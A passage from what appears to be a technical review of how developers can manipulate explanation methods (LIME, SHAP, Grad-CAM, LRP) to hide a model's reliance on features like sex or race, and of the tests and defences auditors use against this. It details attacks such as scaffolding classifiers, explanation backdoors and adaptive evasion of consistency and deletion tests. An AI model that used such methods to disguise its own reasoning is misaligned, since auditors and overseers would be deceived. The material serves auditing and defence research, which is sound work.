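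If the knockoffs are exact, a mixed record has the same distribution as a real one, and no detector can tell them apart better than chance. In practice the auditor has to estimate the distribution, and an attacker with more data may be able to detect errors in the estimate. The attacker could also look at several queries together, since SHAP repeats some of the applicant's values in many of them.

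Knockoffs can also hide a bias by themselves. If the records contain both sex and a title coded in the same way, the two entries must still match after either one is replaced. The knockoff of sex must therefore equal sex. Replacing sex with its knockoff then changes nothing, so sex gets a score of zero even if the model openly discriminates by sex.

### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

Chauhan and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP. LIME's explanations hold up against poor detectors, while SHAP's deteriorate more slowly as the detector improves. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, SHLIME identified race as the most important feature for more than 80% of the records until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75, after which the percentage fell gradually.

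These results come from detectors trained against LIME or SHAP separately. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would need a detector trained against SHLIME, which they did not build. An attack using such a detector would probably be easy, since Mia and Pritom trained a detector on the queries of both methods.

Multiplication is also a poor way to combine the scores, because a product is close to zero whenever either factor is. An attacker who hides race from LIME alone reduces race's SHLIME score to about zero, however high its SHAP score. The random feature that replaces race in LIME's explanation has a SHAP score near zero, so its product is also small. Noise may then determine the ranking. An auditor who read the two explanations separately would see LIME attribute the decisions to the random feature and SHAP attribute them to race, and would have a reason to investigate.

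## Detecting manipulation by testing whether explanations are consistent

An auditor without the original model to compare with can still look for contradictions. A faithful attribution map should broadly agree with maps from other methods, with the change in the score when the highlighted features are removed, and with maps for nearly identical inputs or from nearly identical models. A consistency test checks one of these relationships. Most published attacks were not designed to pass such tests, so they show how the tests perform against a manipulator who does not expect them, not against an adaptive attacker, who knows the test and trains the model to pass it.

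### Agreement between methods

If a manipulator has trained a network to give false Grad-CAM maps, an auditor who also computes LRP or gradient maps will see a conflict, unless the manipulation has transferred to those maps. Heo and colleagues measured how often this transfer happens. Each row of the table describes one network after location fooling. The last three columns give the percentage of validation images for which each method's map met Heo and colleagues' threshold for showing the frame of the picture. The LRP and gradient maps are both computed backward through the network only as far as a late layer.

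| Network | Method attacked | Grad-CAM | LRP | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 89.2 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| VGG19 | LRP | 0.8 | 87.5 | 66.8 |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50 | LRP | 42.1 | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 81.8 | 0.4 | 92.1 |
| DenseNet121 | LRP | 35.7 | 26.6 | 88.2 |

The VGG19 attacked through Grad-CAM would fail a test of whether explanation methods agree, because its Grad-CAM maps show the frame for about 90% of images and its other maps almost never do. The ResNet50 attacked through LRP would pass if the auditor compared LRP only with gradients, because both methods falsely show the frame on more than 80% of the images.

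Attacks on LRP generally spread further than attacks on Grad-CAM. When Heo and colleagues swapped the elephant and fire-engine maps of ResNet50 through LRP, the swap succeeded on about a third of the LRP maps but on 90.5% and 75% of the Grad-CAM maps, which they had not targeted. They think manipulations transfer partly because all three methods use gradients, but they don't explain why attacks on LRP spread further. The high gradient figures for DenseNet121 need some caution because gradient maps at this layer are noisy and Heo and colleagues give no rates for unmanipulated networks. Some of these maps may therefore meet the lenient threshold without a visible frame.

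To turn this comparison into a test, the auditor needs a measure of agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, defined six such measures after interviewing 25 data scientists about what they regard as a disagreement. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of features that two explanations have in common among their top $k$. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. Another measure is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings,

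$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

An overall correlation is a poor way to find a single hidden feature. If one method ranks sex first, another ranks it last, and both put the other features in the same order, the correlation is $1 - 6/(n+1)$ for $n$ features. This is 0.6 for the 14 features of the Adult data and 0.94 for the 99 features of Communities and Crime, where the two explanations would seem to agree almost perfectly. An auditor who is worried about sex should directly compare its rank in the two explanations.

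Methods also disagree about honest models, which is the greater difficulty. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to ordinary models for tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on their version of COMPAS, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several defendants' records. For a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, although LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score larger patches of the image, reached 0.90. Of the 25 data scientists, 21 said they often ran into such disagreements at work.

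The auditor therefore has to know how much methods normally disagree, and should choose two that normally agree. But methods often agree because they compute similar things, and a manipulation that fools one is then likely to fool the other. Krishna and colleagues found strong agreement between plain gradients and SmoothGrad on tabular data, and the façade network that highlighted the first word of every film review fooled both. Integrated gradients exposed that manipulation, but they also consistently conflicted with plain gradients on COMPAS, where nobody had manipulated the model.

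LIME and Kernel SHAP may be a better pair to compare where they normally agree, since a scaffolding classifier built against LIME did not fool SHAP. An adaptive attacker can still fool both, as Mia and Pritom did by training one detector on the queries of both methods. For gradient methods, the attacker can add several maps to the fooling loss or rely on the manipulation of one map carrying over to others. Anders and colleagues show examples where the 42 appears in a single manipulated model's input gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

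Developers can even train a model mainly to make its explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how a developer can control the disagreement between explanation methods through the training objective, so that users get less contradictory explanations. A manipulator could use the same objective to pass this test, so an auditor cannot conclude from agreement alone that the explanations are faithful. Faithful explanations would not prove that the model is fair either, as the replication by Begley and colleagues showed.

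### Removing what the map highlights

A deletion test compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. The auditor removes the regions of an image in the order in which the map ranks them, for example by painting them grey, and records the score of the predicted class after each step. If the map is right, the score should fall quickly. The usual statistic is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

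$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the score, $x^{(0)}$ the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ removals. If three removals lower the score from 0.9 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1, the AOPC is 0.5. If a worse order gives 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the AOPC is about 0.28. The auditor averages the AOPC over many images and compares this average with the result for a random order.

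Heo and colleagues ran this test on a DenseNet121 whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated with top-k fooling. They used 10,000 validation images and three orders of removal: one based on the original network's maps, one based on the manipulated network's maps, and one random. With the order from the original maps, the two networks' scores fell almost identically, so the manipulated network still depended on much the same regions as before. With the order from the manipulated maps, both networks' scores fell more slowly than with the random order.

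An auditor can reproduce the important part of this result without the original network, because the manipulated map did worse than chance on the manipulated network. But top-k fooling is easy for the deletion test to detect, because it trains the network so that its map gives low scores to the pixels that matter most, and the test therefore removes them late. Heo and colleagues also report average curves for only one manipulated network, which does not show how often the test would detect other manipulated networks.

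A manipulation that hides a single feature would hardly change the curve. If a loan model relies on twelve features and its explanation is wrong only about sex, the auditor still removes the other eleven in a sensible order. Testing the suspicious feature alone is better. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2020) includes a theorem that if two inputs differ in only one feature and receive different decisions, an explanation that always gives this feature a score of zero must have omitted something. The paper notes that a data set may not contain such a pair. An auditor who can query the model can create one, although the new input may be unrealistic.

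### When a false map passes the deletion test

Unrealistic inputs are the main weakness of deletion tests. The bank that hid its weight on gender shows how badly they can mislead. Its manipulated weights are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, and the man in the example has an income of 1, pays 0.4 in tax and gets a score of 1.0. The auditor now removes features by setting them to zero:

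| Features removed | Score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| Income | −399.1 | −400.1 |
| Income and tax together | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Removing income alone produces a record of a man who pays income tax but has no income. The model's score collapses, which seems to confirm the false map's ranking of income far above gender. Removing income and tax together preserves the relation between them, and the features return to their true order of importance. The deletion test has the same weakness as the gradient map here, because both measure the model's response to records that never occur.

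Images with parts deleted are unrealistic too, since real photographs do not contain grey rectangles. For text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) measured how often an alteration makes a news text less probable than 99% of the original sentences. With an instruction-tuned version of the language model Gemma, masking words made the text this improbable in 86 to 98% of cases, and erasing them did so in 12 to 60%. With a version fine-tuned on the task, none of the standard alterations did so in more than about 5% of cases. When a second language model rewrote the words instead, the rate for the instruction-tuned version was 4.5 to 6.4%.

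Realistic replacements therefore make the test more reliable. A bank's auditor could replace an applicant's income and tax together, using another applicant's values, and an image auditor could fill a region with pixels from a similar photograph. Krishna and colleagues mention another remedy, Remove and Retrain, in which the auditor removes the top features from the training data and retrains the model, so that inputs with those gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. But retraining produces a new model, and the auditor needs to know about the one the company submitted.

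An honest model can also fail the test. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. They tested two detectors, neither of which they had manipulated, and compared maps from various explanation methods with controls that ignore the detector, including random noise, a blob in the centre and the edges in the picture. A map passed only if deleting what it highlighted changed the detector's score more than deleting what the control highlighted, with the confidence interval for the difference entirely above zero.

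In the deletion test, no map did better than random noise on the earlier detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. On the final detector, 12 of 17 maps beat noise on edited photographs and 8 did on fully generated ones, but none of the Grad-CAM variants beat it on either. An auditor who took a failed deletion test as a sign of manipulation would have accused an honest developer. The auditor could still reject those maps as evidence, because a map that does no better than noise has not identified what the model relies on, whatever caused it to fail.

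Kuturin and colleagues add that such a failure does not prove a map is empty, because the result depends on the sample size and on what fills the deleted region. Their intervals treat photographs of the same scene as one observation. This also matters in an audit, because a thousand near-copies of one image are much weaker evidence than a thousand different images.

An adaptive attacker can exploit the difference between real and altered inputs, as a scaffolding classifier does with LIME's queries. If the false map highlights the frame of the picture, the attacker can train the network to lose confidence whenever the frame is grey, which need not change its accuracy on real photographs. None of the experiments described here included such an attacker. The auditor can make the attack harder by choosing realistic replacements after receiving the model, because the attacker then has to change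 how the network responds to images that resemble real ones.

### Small changes to the inputs

Stability tests compare a classifier's explanations for nearly identical inputs. The auditor adds a little noise to an input, recomputes the explanation map and measures how much it changes. This might detect manipulation that alters the map by adding a tiny, steep ripple to the classifier's output, because the ripple's slope varies over very short distances.

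The maps of honest networks also change. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise alone could replace most of the highest-scoring pixels with others. The test can work only if the manipulated model's maps are noticeably less stable than those of honest networks, and many manipulations would make the maps more stable.

A recent stability measure illustrates this problem. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, proposed an Explanation Stability Score for text classifiers. It takes pairs of inputs with the same label, computes a vector of SHAP scores for each and averages the cosine similarity of the $N$ pairs:

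$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v_1^{(i)}\cdot v_2^{(i)}}{\|v_1^{(i)}\|\,\|v_2^{(i)}\|}$$

A score near 1 means the explanations are nearly proportional to each other. Sakib and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model reasons consistently, and they also compare the original texts with paraphrases. They tested ordinary sentiment classifiers, not manipulated ones, and acknowledge that the score includes noise from SHAP itself.

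If an auditor applied the same formula to heatmaps, a network whose heatmaps show a 42 for every picture would score close to 1. An unmanipulated network would score lower, because its heatmaps highlight different places in different pictures. An auditor checking for manipulations with a fixed target should therefore be suspicious of maps that are too similar. An attacker could evade this check by choosing a different, plausible target for each image.

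Stable explanations do not guarantee stable decisions either. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TSEF, an attack that alters single inputs without changing the model. TSEF adjusts a recording, such as an electrocardiogram, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer the attacker has chosen while the explanation still highlights the part that justified the right one. It may change each value by at most a tenth of the recording's range.

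On the artificial data set LowVar, TSEF obtained the chosen answer in 84.8% of cases, and its explanations scored 0.845 for similarity to the reference, where 1 is a perfect match. A standard attack that targeted only the decision succeeded in 84.6% of cases, but its explanations scored 0.258. An auditor who compared explanations would probably have noticed the standard attack and missed TSEF. Small random changes almost never produced the chosen answer, and their explanations scored 0.786, so TSEF's inputs looked more consistent than the noisy ones. The results were weaker on other data, such as a harder artificial set where TSEF succeeded in 56.8% of cases with an explanation score of 0.577.

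These examples used TimeX++, an explanation method specific to time series. The full-disguise backdoor alters the weights to get the same result, a changed decision with an unchanged map. In both cases the auditor should check whether the explanation changes when the decision does.

### Small changes to the weights

The auditor can also add noise to the weights, an idea from work on adversarial inputs, which sometimes lose their effect when a defender adds a little noise to them. If a manipulation were also sensitive to small changes in the weights, noise might restore the original maps or reduce accuracy faster than it does in an unmanipulated network.

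Heo and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of an original ResNet50 and one manipulated by location fooling through LRP. The accuracy of the two networks fell in much the same way, and the fooling success rate did not change radically. The noise neither exposed nor removed the manipulation, which was about as robust as the network's ability to classify. This is only one network and one attack, but the result is plausible because the fine-tuning had spread the change over ordinary weights.

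Cruder manipulations can be more sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the bank's linear model, a 0.1% error in the income weight shifts the man's score by 0.4, while the same relative error in the original gender weight shifts it by 0.0009. Adding noise to the weights would therefore reveal this manipulation immediately. An adaptive attacker could use a smaller multiplier or, when fine-tuning a network, add random noise to the weights during training.

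### Comparison with another model

An auditor who has the original model can run the same explanation method on both models and measure the difference between their maps, for instance with the mean squared error or SSIM. A client who suspects that a supplier has manipulated a public VGG19 can download the original and compare the two. A large difference shows that the retraining changed the explanations, though harmless retraining also changes them somewhat.

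Without the original, the auditor can train reference models. They do not need the company's training data, because they can learn from the answers that the company's model gives. Schneider and colleagues designed such a procedure, called ConsistencyChecker, for a provider that supplies its own explanations:

1. Collect inputs along with the provider's decisions and explanations.
2. Train several reference models to reproduce the decisions, each with somewhat different settings, on a random selection of at least a third of the inputs.
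3. Compute explanations of the reference models with a trusted method and average them.
4. Measure how far each model's explanations lie from this average.
5. Check whether the provider's explanations lie unusually far from it.

For a model $M$ with explanations $h(x;M)$, the distance in the fourth step is

$$s(M) = \frac{1}{n|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i(x;M)-\bar h_i(x)\big)^2$$

where $S$ is the set of inputs, $n$ is the number of features and $\bar h$ is the average explanation of the reference models. The last step uses a normal distribution, fitted to the distances of the reference models, to calculate the probability of a deviation as large as the provider's. A low probability calls for further investigation.

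Schneider and colleagues considered a provider who computes explanations correctly and then alters them. Their procedure should also detect some manipulated models, because a reference model learns the decisions on real data but not the slopes that the manipulator chose away from the data. A logistic regression trained from near-zero weights to reproduce the bank's probabilities would have weights of about 0.9 for gender, 0.086 for income and 0.034 for tax. Gender would receive 90% of the total attribution for the man in the example, compared with 0.1% in the bank's own model.

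For neural networks the difference may be less clear. The gradient maps of independently trained networks can keep traces of their different random starting weights, so they differ even when nobody has manipulated them. The company's maps can deviate further without looking unusual when the reference models disagree more with one another. An adaptive attacker can also train reference models and choose a misleading target explanation that falls within the normal range of those models' explanations. Comparisons on clean inputs also miss a well-made backdoor.

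Schneider and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples. They manipulated Grad-CAM explanations of text classifiers either by setting the scores of certain words to zero or by multiplying every score by a random factor. A separate classifier learned to recognise dishonest cases from the text, the decision and the explanation. Given enough knowledge of the subject, such classifiers detected seemingly minor deceptions with an accuracy of more than 80%.

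That knowledge cannot always come from the model's answers. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a provider who calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat, and supplies matching explanations. Someone who does not know what cats and dogs look like cannot distinguish this provider from an honest one who uses the words the other way round.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the best-known tests of explanation methods. Their parameter randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step, the tester recomputes the saliency map and compares it with the original. The map should change greatly. If it stays the same, the explanation method does not depend on the learned weights.

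Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between the maps in several ways, including SSIM and the Spearman correlation with and without the signs of the scores. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when the network had become useless.

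For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps because both methods multiply by the input. A person judging these maps by eye could mistake the map of a useless network for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradients and Grad-CAM again gave clearly different maps for the two networks.

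Both tests evaluate the explanation method, so passing them doesn't show whether someone has manipulated a particular network. Heo and colleagues stress that they could fool Grad-CAM even though it passes. The two findings are compatible because a manipulator changes the map by changing the weights, which works only if the map depends on the weights. An edge detector ignores the weights, so nobody can manipulate it this way, but it also explains nothing about the network. The tests are useful for ruling out such methods before an audit.

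Even this use has limits, because the results depend on the data, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). That paper trained different networks to classify different objects in the same images. The tester therefore knows which object determines each network's label, and a good method should highlight that object. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, although guided backpropagation had failed the original test. An auditor can use similar tasks to check that a method works on honest networks, but not to check a model that a company has already trained for another purpose.

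An adaptive attacker who targets Grad-CAM or gradients can ignore the randomisation tests, since these methods pass them anyway. An auditor could try to adapt the tests by randomising the suspicious network one layer at a time and looking for a false map that appears or disappears abruptly. This would need data on how manipulated and honest networks usually respond to such randomisation, which neither Heo and colleagues nor Adebayo and colleagues collected.

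### How often a flagged model is manipulated

To interpret a failed test, the auditor has to know how often the test catches manipulated models and how often it flags honest ones. The published evidence rarely includes these rates. Heo and colleagues reported transfer results, deletion curves and a weight-noise experiment for particular networks, but they did not set a threshold and count errors over many manipulated and honest models. Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement only on honest models, and Sakib and colleagues reported no results for their stability score on manipulated models.

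Schneider and colleagues measured their trained detector's accuracy on altered explanations, not on manipulated models. Carmichael and Scheirer's test, using SHAP's queries, separated scaffolding classifiers from unmanipulated models, but those models were few and simple. Baniecki and Biecek wrote in 2023 that attacks designed to get round a defence were still unexplored for explanations, so the tests would probably perform worse against such attacks than the existing figures suggest.

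Even a test with good error rates will mostly flag honest models if manipulation is rare. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of the models submitted to an auditor are manipulated, and that a test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. Of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest | 98 | 882 | 980 |
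| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged model is manipulated is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02 + 0.1\times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

About five out of six flagged models have not been manipulated. A flag still raises the probability of manipulation from 2% to 16%, which justifies closer inspection but not an accusation. If 2% of 1,000 models were manipulated, a test that correctly classified 80% of both manipulated and unmanipulated models would flag 212, of which only 16, or about 8%, would be manipulated. Schneider and colleagues' detector judges single explanations, so an auditor might do better by combining its results for many explanations from the same model.

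Requiring a model to fail two tests before flagging it would reduce false alarms. If both tests had the original error rates and made their mistakes independently, they would flag about 16 manipulated and 10 honest models, so 62% of flagged models would be manipulated. In practice the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a network with noisy gradient maps may fail both the agreement test and the deletion test without any manipulation.

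An adaptive attacker lowers the detection rate without changing the number of false alarms. If the detection rate fell from 90% to 10%, the test would flag 2 manipulated models and 98 honest ones. Only 2% of the flagged models would be manipulated, the same share as among all the models submitted.

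## Explanation methods and model repairs that resist manipulation

An auditor can use an explanation method that is harder to manipulate, or alter the model before explaining it, instead of testing whether someone has manipulated the model. An honest developer can also use some of these defences to protect a model from outsiders.

### Keeping only the slopes along the data

Anders and colleagues proposed tangent-space projection, which discards the part of the gradient that their own attack exploits. If $h(x)$ is the ordinary gradient map and $P$ projects onto the directions that run along the data manifold at $x$, the projected explanation is

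$$\hat h(x) = P\,h(x)$$

Two models that agree everywhere on the manifold therefore get identical projected maps, however much their full maps differ.

The bank that hid its weight on gender shows how this works. All its records are perpendicular to $n = (0, 0.4, -1)$, so the projection removes the component of the weights $w$ that points along $n$:

$$Pw = w - \frac{w\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n$$

The fraction is $0.04/1.16$ for the original weights, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, and $1160.04/1.16$ for the manipulated weights, $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$. Both calculations give about $(0.90, 0.086, 0.034)$, so gender again makes up 90% of the attribution for the man with an income of 1.

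Tax now has a small weight, although the original model did not use it. The projected map shows how the score changes among real applicants, whose tax rises with their income, and not which columns the model uses. If the records also contained a title that duplicates gender, the projection would give 0.45 to each, whether the model used gender, the title or both, so the bank would gain nothing by moving the weight from one to the other.

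An auditor seldom knows such relations in advance and has to estimate $P$ from data. Anders and colleagues did this in two ways:

- **Nearest neighbours.** For each image, they found the most similar training images and fitted a flat $d$-dimensional surface as closely as possible to all of them. They used this method for MNIST and FashionMNIST with $d = 30$, which was enough to reconstruct the images well.
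- **Autoencoder.** They trained an autoencoder, whose decoder $D$ turns a short code $z$ into an image. The derivative $\partial D/\partial z$ describes how the image responds to small changes in the code. A singular value decomposition of this derivative finds the $d$ directions in which the image changes most.

Both methods produce $d$ perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$ of length 1, and the projection is $P = \sum_i u_i u_i^T$. Anders and colleagues needed the autoencoder for CIFAR-10 because a photograph's nearest neighbours in that dataset are different pictures, not slight variations of it. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the ten classes. The procedure took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics cards, and they expect it to be difficult and take a lot of computation for ImageNet.

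Errors in the estimate matter most when the manipulation is extreme. If the bank's auditor gets the angle of the plane wrong by only a tenth of a degree, the projection can leave enough of the huge income and tax weights to reduce gender's share from 90% to about 30%.

Features with only two values cause another problem. In the bank's data, any two men are at most 1.1 apart, while a man and a woman are at least 2 apart, so a man's nearest neighbours are all men. A line fitted through them varies in income and tax but not in gender, so gender gets a projected weight of zero. The correct result above depends on knowing the plane that contains both groups.

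On images, the projection largely removed the manipulation. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike and were less noisy than ordinary gradient maps. Anders and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack, fine-tuning a network to make the projected map itself show the number 42. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps resembled the 42 much less than ordinary maps did after the ordinary attack, even when the researchers raised the weight of the fooling loss from 4 to 9.

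This is good evidence, but the theory does not rule out a stronger attack. Projected maps are guaranteed to match only if the two models agree exactly on the data. A tiny, steep ripple in a model's output along the manifold changes the gradients there but hardly affects the predictions. The guarantee is also weaker for integrated gradients, because the line from the baseline to the image usually leaves the manifold. Anders and colleagues used the image's projection for the whole line, which worked better in practice.

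### Removing features without leaving the data

SHAP and similar methods can also stay close to the data if they fill in unknown features with realistic values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) compares three ways to fill them in: fixed baseline values, values from unrelated records, and values that fit the known features. The third, called conditional removal, would replace an unknown tax payment only with payments that match the applicant's income.

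They proved a limit on how far the explanations $\phi$ of two models $f$ and $f'$ can lie apart:

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f',x)\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{D}\;\max|f - f'|$$

where $D$ is the number of features. This holds for Shapley values and for methods that remove one feature at a time. With conditional removal, the maximum covers only realistic inputs. With the other two, it covers every possible input.

For Shapley values, each score is an average of differences between a model's output with the feature known and its output without it. If the two models' outputs are never more than $\epsilon$ apart, each difference changes by at most $2\epsilon$, and so does each score. Adding up the squares of the changes in the $D$ scores gives the formula.

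If a developer retrains an income model and its probabilities change by at most 0.01 for any realistic person, each conditional SHAP score changes by at most 0.02, however much the weights change. The developer therefore cannot use this retraining to reduce the score for sex from 0.3 to nearly zero. With the other two kinds of removal, the limit doesn't protect against a scaffolding classifier. That classifier can give opposite answers to artificial records, so the probabilities can differ by as much as 1, and each score could change by as much as 2.

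Lin and colleagues also cover the cases in between. If a share $Q$ of the filled-in records is realistic and the models differ by at most $\epsilon$ on those, the averaged outputs for probabilities differ by at most

$$\epsilon Q + (1 - Q)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.109 if 90% of the records are realistic and 0.505 if half of them are. The sampling defences for LIME and SHAP work by raising $Q$.

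Lin and colleagues built logistic regression models that gave nearly the same outputs on synthetic data, and conditional removal was indeed the most robust of the three methods. They also cite earlier work in which conditional removal exposed features that attacks on LIME and SHAP had hidden. Conditional removal also works for two-valued features, because it can replace a man with a woman who has the same income.

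The guarantee depends on the largest change in output for any realistic input, so it may not cover a retraining that changes the outputs considerably for a few people. The attack by Dimanov and colleagues, which changed about 10% of the predictions on Adult, may well fall outside a useful limit. Lin and colleagues also assume that the auditor can calculate the conditional averages exactly, but in practice they are hard to estimate accurately. Conditional removal also makes explanations more sensitive to small changes in the input, because the likely values of the unknown features can change quickly when features depend strongly on each other.

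### Averaging several explanations

A defence that takes less computation is to average the explanations from several methods, as Rieger and Hansen (2020) proposed in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*. Suppose four methods each give sex 40% of the total attribution, and a manipulator has trained the model so that a fifth gives it 0%. The average across all five is still 32%. The auditor has to normalise each map first, or a map with very large entries, such as the bank's manipulated gradient, will dominate the average.

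Averaging the rankings from several explanation methods doesn't help if the manipulation affects every method. Across the six rankings that Dimanov and colleagues checked, the manipulation lowered the average rank of sex from 4.9 to 11.8, where 13 is the lowest rank, though the manipulated models may no longer have used sex directly.

An adaptive attacker can also add the average to the fooling loss. The attacker must then compute every map at each training step, but this is no harder in principle than attacking a single map. If the auditor averages signed scores, the attacker does not have to hide the feature from each method, because a positive score from one can cancel a negative score from another. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, point out that similar defences have failed against adaptive attackers who target predictions.

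Averaging also hides disagreements between the methods. A reader who sees only the average of 32% can't tell that one of the five maps conflicts with the other four.

### Certificates for small changes to the weights

Wicker and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds against any attacker who stays within a stated limit. They let each weight $w$ vary between $w - r|w|$ and $w + r|w|$, where $r$ might be 2.5%. Their method then calculates a lower and an upper bound for every entry of the input gradient by passing ranges instead of single numbers forward and then backward through the network. This takes about as long as running the network four times.

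The one-neuron network $f(x) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$, with $v=1$, $w=2$ and $b=-1.5$, has a gradient of 2 at $x=1$. If $v$, $w$ and $b$ may each change by up to 2.5%, the neuron's input stays between 0.41 and 0.59, so the neuron stays on and the gradient lies between 1.90 and 2.10. With $b=-1.95$, the same changes could switch the neuron off, and the range for the gradient widens to between 0 and 2.10. In a large network, many such ranges combine, and the limits soon become too wide to be useful.

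The method certifies an input if no map within the limits would achieve the attacker's goal. In the tests on medical images, the goal was a map with a bright 5-by-5-pixel square at one of 20 positions near the corners. The method rarely certified inputs for ordinary networks, so Wicker and colleagues added the total width of the ranges to the training loss. This lowered accuracy by about 3% on chest X-rays, 5% on skin images and 20% on blood cells, but did not lower it on Adult or German Credit.

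The certificates cover fully connected and convolutional layers, but not pooling or batch normalisation. Wicker and colleagues handled networks with over half a million weights but could not obtain useful limits for VGG16, an image network of the size that the published attacks target.

A certificate for weight changes of up to 2.5% does not cover retraining that changes the weights further. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that, in principle, there is always some classifier outside the certified range with a corrupted gradient. A developer who owns the model can choose any weights, including ones outside that range. An auditor would need a trusted original to check whether the weights are still within the range, and could explain that original instead. The certificate is more useful to someone who starts with a trustworthy model and worries about minor tampering or about rounding the weights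 to save memory.

Wicker and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* gives another such limit for ReLU networks, which depends on the size of the weights and the number of ReLU corners between the original and changed inputs. Penalising large weights during training tightens this limit. Neither limit shows that an explanation is true, since the gradient of the bank's manipulated score is perfectly stable but still misleading.

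Certified training may still make an honest developer's explanations more informative. Wicker and colleagues deliberately biased the labels in the Adult and German Credit datasets and measured the sensitive feature's share of the gradient. This share made the bias much easier to detect in networks with certified training than in the others. They recommend using this measure alongside a fairness evaluation, not in place of one.

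### Removing a backdoor from the normalisation layers

The repair that Kadir and colleagues designed against explanation-aware backdoors targets batch normalisation, which transforms the activations $Z$ in each channel of a convolutional network:

$$Z_{\text{out}} = a\,\frac{Z - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + b$$

Here $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance stored during training, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $a$ and $b$ are a learned scale and shift. Kadir and colleagues found that $a$ and $b$ carry part of the backdoor. Their repair, channel-wise feature normalisation, needs no further training. It drops $a$ and $b$ and recalculates each channel's mean and variance from the images the network is processing.

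They report that the repair cut attack success by about 99% and the error between the original and the attacked model's explanations by 91%. The detailed results are more uneven. The table shows red-herring attacks on CIFAR-10, all of which succeeded on 100% of triggered images before the repair. The map errors use the same measure as the attack's training loss, either mean squared error (MSE) or a measure based on SSIM.

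| Explanation and measure | Map error before | After | Reduction (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, MSE | 0.21 | 0.03 | 86 | 4 |
| Grad-CAM, MSE | 0.35 | 0.04 | 89 | 1 |
| Relevance-CAM, MSE | 0.30 | 0.02 | 93 | 1 |
| Gradient, SSIM | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, SSIM | 0.56 | 0.14 | 75 | 1 |
| Relevance-CAM, SSIM | 0.55 | 0.17 | 69 | 1 |

The repair almost always restored the prediction, but it restored the explanation map less well when the attack had used SSIM. It worked least well on plain gradients, and Kadir and colleagues attribute this to the instability of gradient maps. On traffic signs, a full-disguise attack that targeted gradients still succeeded on 57% of triggered images after the repair.

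For backdoors that change only the explanation, the repair left accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images at 91%, but accuracy on triggered images fell by 3 to 14 percentage points. Softplus smoothing, an older defence, was much less effective. When Kadir and colleagues used it in training, attacks on the prediction still succeeded on at least 93% of triggered images.

The repair works best on more than five images at a time. Because the mean and variance come from the whole batch, the prediction for one person's image can depend on the other images in the batch. That would be awkward in an audit, where the same input should always get the same prediction.

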